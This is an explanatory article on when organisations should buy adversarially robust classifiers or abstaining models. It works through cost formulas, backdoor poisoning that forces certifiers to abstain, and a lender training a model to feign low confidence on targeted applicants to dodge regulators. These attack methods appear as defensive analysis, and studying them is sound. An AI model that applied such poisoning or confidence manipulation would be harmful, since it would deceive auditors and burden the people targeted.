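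Attackers may not need to change the input, because they can submit ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. It takes 20 attempts on average if the error rate is 5%, and 10 if it is 10%. Adversarial training usually raises the error rate on ordinary inputs, which makes this attack easier.

Robustness to small changes also gave little protection against large ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, then the best defence on that data set, by changing only the background pixels around each digit. The digits remained readable, but the network misclassified all of them. A second attack drew a randomly placed line across the image. It needed no knowledge of the network and took a median of six attempts to cause an error.

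Sometimes a later check makes an attack pointless. A forged cheque that only a machine misreads is likely to fail when a bank teller looks at it. A driver could alter a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but people can review the photographs, and anyone who gets a ticket by mistake can challenge it. However, a clear spray that overexposes the plate would fool the reviewer as well as the camera.

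### The argument that most organisations can do without robust models

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that most organisations have no immediate need for robust models. Robust training can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, and it lowers accuracy. Attackers also tend to have easier options. Someone who wants to change a patient's diagnosis can edit the medical record instead of perturbing the scan, and malware authors can hide their code with widely available "packing" tools.

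Attackers also do worse when they don't know the model. Raff and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Richards and colleagues in which attackers with realistic, partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers who knew everything.

Many controls outside the model cost less than robust training. A company can require a credit card or a security key before it accepts inputs, which makes attackers easier to trace. It can also retrain the model every quarter, which may stop attacks that took months to develop. In China, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past face recognition in a tax-invoice system and took $77 million. Raff and colleagues would prefer to register users in person and give each one a cryptographic key, rather than make the face recogniser more robust.

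They support the argument with a simple sum. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost through robust training, and p the share of inputs that come from attackers. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. Assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model gets attacked inputs wrong only as often as any others. The two models then cost the same when

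$$c_n(1-p)(1-A)+c_a\,p\;=\;c_n(1-p)(1-A+z)+c_a\,p\,(1-A+z)$$

If the two costs are equal, they cancel. The left side becomes 1 − A + pA and the right side becomes 1 − A + z, so the models break even at

$$z=pA$$

The robust model has a lower expected loss only if its drop in accuracy is smaller than pA, where p is the fraction of inputs that are attacks and A is the ordinary accuracy. If ordinary accuracy is 95% and attacks make up 1% of inputs, pA is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be more than 94.05% accurate.

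Training costs further raise the error cost at which the robust model pays off. If robust training adds D to the cost of each prediction, an error must cost more than D/(pA − z). Suppose the robust model loses 0.5 points of accuracy and costs an extra $90,000 to train, spread over 10 million predictions. D is then 0.9 cents, pA − z is 0.0045, and each error must cost more than $2.

Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, for banks and other high-value targets, and for companies whose models go into other companies' products. They also accept that robust methods are among the few real options when attackers can study their own copy of a product. Researchers did this with the antivirus program Cylance. They worked out its list of trusted files and added text from those files to malware, which the program then labeled harmless.

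The paper advises even other organisations to include robustness in their long-term plans. As companies fix their other weaknesses, attacking the model eventually becomes the easiest way in.

### How far the sum depends on its assumptions

Equal costs are the least realistic assumption, as Raff and colleagues themselves point out. A borrower who gets a loan by mistake may repay it, while a fraudster will have moved the money abroad. If a successful attack costs r times as much as an ordinary error, solving the same equation for z gives

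$$z=\frac{r\,p\,A}{1-p+r\,p}$$

With A at 95% and p at 1%, the robust model can lose up to 8.7 points of accuracy before it becomes the worse choice when r is 10, and up to 48 points when r is 100. A higher r can therefore reverse the verdict against robust models even if the number of attacks doesn't rise. A lender who loses 100 times as much to a fraudster as to an honest mistake should take almost any robust model.

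The calculation also overstates the case for robust models, because it assumes they withstand nearly every attack. The best CIFAR-10 classifier withstands about 75%, and only within a small norm ball. If the robust model withstands a share w of attacks, the break-even loss is rpw/(1−p). With w at 0.75 and r at 10, this is 7.6 points, which is also the average accuracy loss on CIFAR-10. An organisation with these numbers would have little reason to prefer either model.

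Assuming that all attacks on the ordinary model succeed errs in the other direction, by overstating the benefit of a robust model. If only a third of them succeed, the benefit falls to roughly a third of the estimate.

The attack share is the hardest number to estimate. Raff and colleagues rate it as "low" or "medium" for different kinds of attack, based on their own judgement. Published incidents are a poor guide because victims may not notice or disclose that someone has fooled their model.

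AI agents can now write and run attack code, so an attack no longer needs an expert at every step. This weakens the argument that attackers won't make the effort. But AI also makes phishing and ordinary break-ins easier, so criminals won't necessarily switch to adversarial examples. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states that attacks on machine learning have worked under real-world conditions and that their sophistication and impact have steadily increased. If the attack share rose from 1% to 5%, the break-even loss at equal costs would rise from 0.95 to 4.75 points.

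The share also depends on the model. Once an attack works, the people who found it will use it again and may pass it on. A low share on a system that nobody has yet learned to fool is therefore weak evidence that the share will stay low.

Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of predictions against careful human labels. The error rate in the sample roughly caps the share of successful attacks, since every successful attack is an error. But a reviewer can't distinguish an error caused by an invisible change to the input from an ordinary mistake. If the model had a 5% error rate before launch and the audit finds 6%, attacks might account for the extra point. An audit of 500 predictions has a sampling error of about one point, so the increase could also be due to chance. An audit of 5,000 reduces the sampling error to about 0.3 points.

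### The case for robust models anyway

In the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, co-author Ian Goodfellow disagrees with the others about the test set attack and offers an alternative view. He argues that security depends less on how many errors a model makes than on how easily attackers can find them, repeat them and use them on other models. FGSM finds an error on most undefended models in a single step, even though the images that cause such errors are a tiny share of all possible images.

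He also thinks it is usually too optimistic to assume that attackers are never present and too pessimistic to assume that they always are. The paper reproduces a comparison by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow that shows the break-even point for some models from 2018. One robust model was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Another was never the best choice, however common attacks were. The percentage is out of date, but anyone can plot the same comparison for current models.

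The calculation leaves out another reason to use adversarial training. Detectors that never trained on attacked images let through nearly every attack designed to evade them. An organisation can therefore rely on such a detector's abstentions instead of a robust model only if attackers are not trying to evade it.

### Adding abstention to the sum

Suppose a company handles 10,000 inputs a day, 100 of them from attackers. An ordinary error costs 1, a successful attack costs 10, and an abstention costs 0.2. These numbers are invented, as are those for the three models:

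- The standard model gets 5% of ordinary inputs wrong and falls for every attack.
- The robust model gets 10% of ordinary inputs wrong and withstands 70 of the 100 attacks.
- The abstaining model gets 3% of ordinary inputs wrong, abstains on 5%, and catches 40 attacks.

The standard model makes 495 errors on the 9,900 ordinary inputs and loses 1,000 to attacks, for a total of 1,495. The robust model makes 990 errors and loses 300 to attacks, for a total of 1,290.

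The abstaining model makes 297 errors, which add 297 to its total loss, and abstains on 495 ordinary inputs, which adds 99. Catching 40 attacks adds 8, and missing the other 60 adds 600. The total is 1,004, so this model looks like the best of the three.

But the figure of 40 caught attacks may come from a test with a fixed attack. If an attacker adapts to the detector and is never caught, the abstaining model's total rises to 1,396. That is higher than the robust model's total, and would be even if abstentions added nothing to it. Each caught attack lowers the total by 9.8, so the abstaining model does better than the robust one only if it catches at least 11 of the 100 attacks. The company therefore needs good evidence that the catch rate stays above about 11% when the attacker knows the detector, but it doesn't need to know the precise rate.

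The table shows how the totals change with the number of attacks.

| Model | No attacks | 100 attacks | 500 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 500 | 1,495 | 5,475 |
| Robust | 1,000 | 1,290 | 2,450 |
| Abstaining, catches 40% | 400 | 1,004 | 3,420 |
| Abstaining, catches none | 400 | 1,396 | 5,380 |

Without attacks, the abstaining model has the lowest expected loss because it avoids some ordinary errors. It stays ahead of the robust model until attacks reach about 1.9% of inputs, provided it still catches 40% of them. The robust model overtakes the standard one at a much lower attack rate, about 0.7%.

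The comparison also depends on the penalty for an abstention. With 100 attacks and 40 caught, the abstaining model loses its lead over the robust one once that penalty exceeds about 0.73. Whether 0.2 or 0.73 is closer to the real penalty depends on what happens to the 535 inputs the model didn't answer.

### Attackers who want an abstention

So far the attacker has wanted a wrong answer, but some attackers would be satisfied with none. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, studied systems that answer only when they can certify the answer and otherwise use a fallback. If a is the share of inputs on which the model abstains, the average cost of an input is

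$$c_{\text{total}}=c_{\text{model}}+a\,c_{\text{fallback}}$$

A person takes roughly 1,000 times as long as a model to classify something. If the model takes 1 unit of time per input and a person takes 1,000 to review each abstention, the average time per input is 31 units at an abstention rate of 3% and 661 units at 66%.

Their attack can cause a rise of about this size. The attacker adds images equal to 1% of the training set, each with a white square in the corner and a random label. The network can't learn a consistent label for images with the square, so its scores for the different classes stay close together and the certifier can't prove that the label is safe. The attacker later adds the square to any image on which they want the classifier to abstain.

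Without the attack, a network trained for certification on MNIST could certify 97% of images with the square at ε = 0.02. After the attack, it could certify only 34% of them. It could still certify 97% of ordinary images, so a developer who tested only those would not notice the attack. The largest drop in any experiment was 95 percentage points, and existing defences against hidden triggers had little or no effect.

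Lorenz and colleagues describe how this could disrupt an app store that sends uncertified apps to human reviewers. The attacker hides the trigger in a code library that many developers use. Every app with that library then needs a manual review, and the backlog delays new apps and security updates.

In the company example, reviewers already receive 535 inputs a day. If they can handle 600, an attacker needs to cause only 65 more abstentions a day to reach that limit. Beyond it, the queue grows and the price of 0.2 no longer applies. Managers may be tempted to lower the abstention threshold to clear the backlog, which would help an attacker who wants the classifier to make errors.

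Attackers don't need access to the training data if they can alter their own inputs to raise the model's uncertainty. A model that abstains on a fixed share of inputs is also vulnerable to attacks that lower its uncertainty. When Feng and colleagues lowered the uncertainty of Bayesian neural networks on unfamiliar images, most of the networks' abstentions were on ordinary images.

Neither robustness with abstention nor the third requirement helps here, because both allow abstentions under attack. If a system has a limited number of reviewers, either requirement should include a limit on the share of inputs on which an attacker can force an abstention. Limiting how much each account can submit would also help, for the same reason that sign-up checks deter other attacks.

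### Fallbacks that are worse than the model

Some systems use another program as the fallback, such as a simpler but more robust model. This avoids a queue but lowers accuracy. If the main model is right 95% of the time and the fallback 80%, the whole system is right about 94% of the time when it uses the fallback for 5% of inputs. If an attacker raises that share to 60%, overall accuracy drops to 86%.

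Human reviewers who handle abstentions also make mistakes. Gilmer and colleagues note that small perturbations can fool people who have little time to look. The people who labelled attacked CIFAR-10 images for Bartoldson and colleagues couldn't reliably recognise about 7% of the test set. A reviewer with only a few seconds per input may do worse than the sum assumes, so the organisation should test reviewers on attacked inputs too.

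An authentication system can refuse access until it knows who the user is, but a moving car may have no safe way to pause when it can't read a sign. Lorenz and colleagues give the example of a supplier who sells a carmaker a sign-recognition model with a hidden trigger. A small sticker on a sign makes the model abstain, and the driver has to take over. If the driver isn't ready, or if stopping would cause a collision, abstaining could do as much harm as an error.

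In such a task, the developer should either require strict robustness or design the rest of the car to stay safe without the sign. The second option seems more promising, because cars must also cope with signs that have fallen down, and strict robustness doesn't help with those.

### Who gets the abstentions

An overall abstention rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a service has 9,000 users from one group and 1,000 from another, and it abstains on 500 of them, or 5%. If 300 of the 500 come from the smaller group, the rates are 2.2% for the larger group and 30% for the smaller. This could happen without ill intent if the training data contained few examples from the smaller group. If abstention means a second interview or a three-week wait, the smaller group faces most of these burdens, and the average of 0.2 in the sum doesn't reflect that. Reporting abstentions, errors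 and waiting times separately for each group would reveal such differences.

An operator can also create the difference on purpose. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender who wants to turn away certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender trains the model to give low-confidence predictions for these people, then sends them through a tiresome review in the hope that they will give up, so regulators see few rejections.

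Their method, Mirage, trains normally on everyone else. For the targeted applicants, it teaches the model to give the correct class a probability of

$$\varepsilon+\frac{1-\varepsilon}{C}$$

where C is the number of classes and ε is now a small bias towards the right answer, not a distance. With two classes and ε at 0.2, the correct class gets 0.6. The model still gives the right answer, but it abstains if the threshold is 0.8.

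One test of this used a set of loan records. The targets were applicants under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted money for home improvements, about 2% of the data. The model's accuracy stayed at about 92% overall and about 94% on the targeted applicants, so an audit that looked only at accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

A calibration audit can reveal the trick, because predictions made with 60% confidence are right about 94% of the time for the targeted applicants, a gap of more than 30 points. The gap for all predictions at that confidence level was 11 points, presumably because some of the other applicants were genuinely hard to judge.

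The lender might give the auditor false confidence scores, so the proposed audit includes a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the lender prove the scores came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights. The proof took 0.42 seconds per record for the loan model but 333 seconds per image for a larger model that estimated age from faces. At that rate, auditing 1,000 faces would take almost four days.

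Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the audit works only if the auditor's data include enough people from the targeted group, and that honest models can be badly calibrated too. Adversarial training makes miscalibration worse because it lowers confidence, so developers should recalibrate robust models before an audit.

The audit also doesn't cover what happens after an abstention, so a lender could pass it and still make the review slower for some people than for others.

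### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Developers must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples.

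The article sets no ε or minimum robust accuracy, and it doesn't specify whether a system should use robustness or abstention. It allows for "backup or fail-safe plans", and the duty to detect attacks suggests that abstention can be part of how a system complies. But systems must also resist attempts to alter their performance, which seems to cover an attacker who forces abstentions. The article also doesn't specify how to count abstentions in the declared accuracy, so buyers should ask for the coverage as well.

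The Commission has the task of encouraging benchmarks and measurement methods, which may eventually make "appropriate" more precise. Until then, a sensible way to justify the chosen level is to write out the cost sum with the evidence for each number.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is 2 August 2028 (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*).

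In the United States, following the NIST report is voluntary. The report classifies attacks mainly by what they damage. For systems that classify or predict, the main categories are availability (whether the system works when people need it), integrity (whether its outputs are right) and privacy, with a separate category for attacks through suppliers. Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the use.

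The classification is a useful checklist for the first step of the procedure, although it has a gap for models that abstain. Its index lists poisoned training data under availability, which covers the attack by Lorenz and colleagues, but lists evasion (altering inputs to a trained model) only under integrity. Someone who uses the index could therefore overlook an attacker who alters inputs to make the model abstain.
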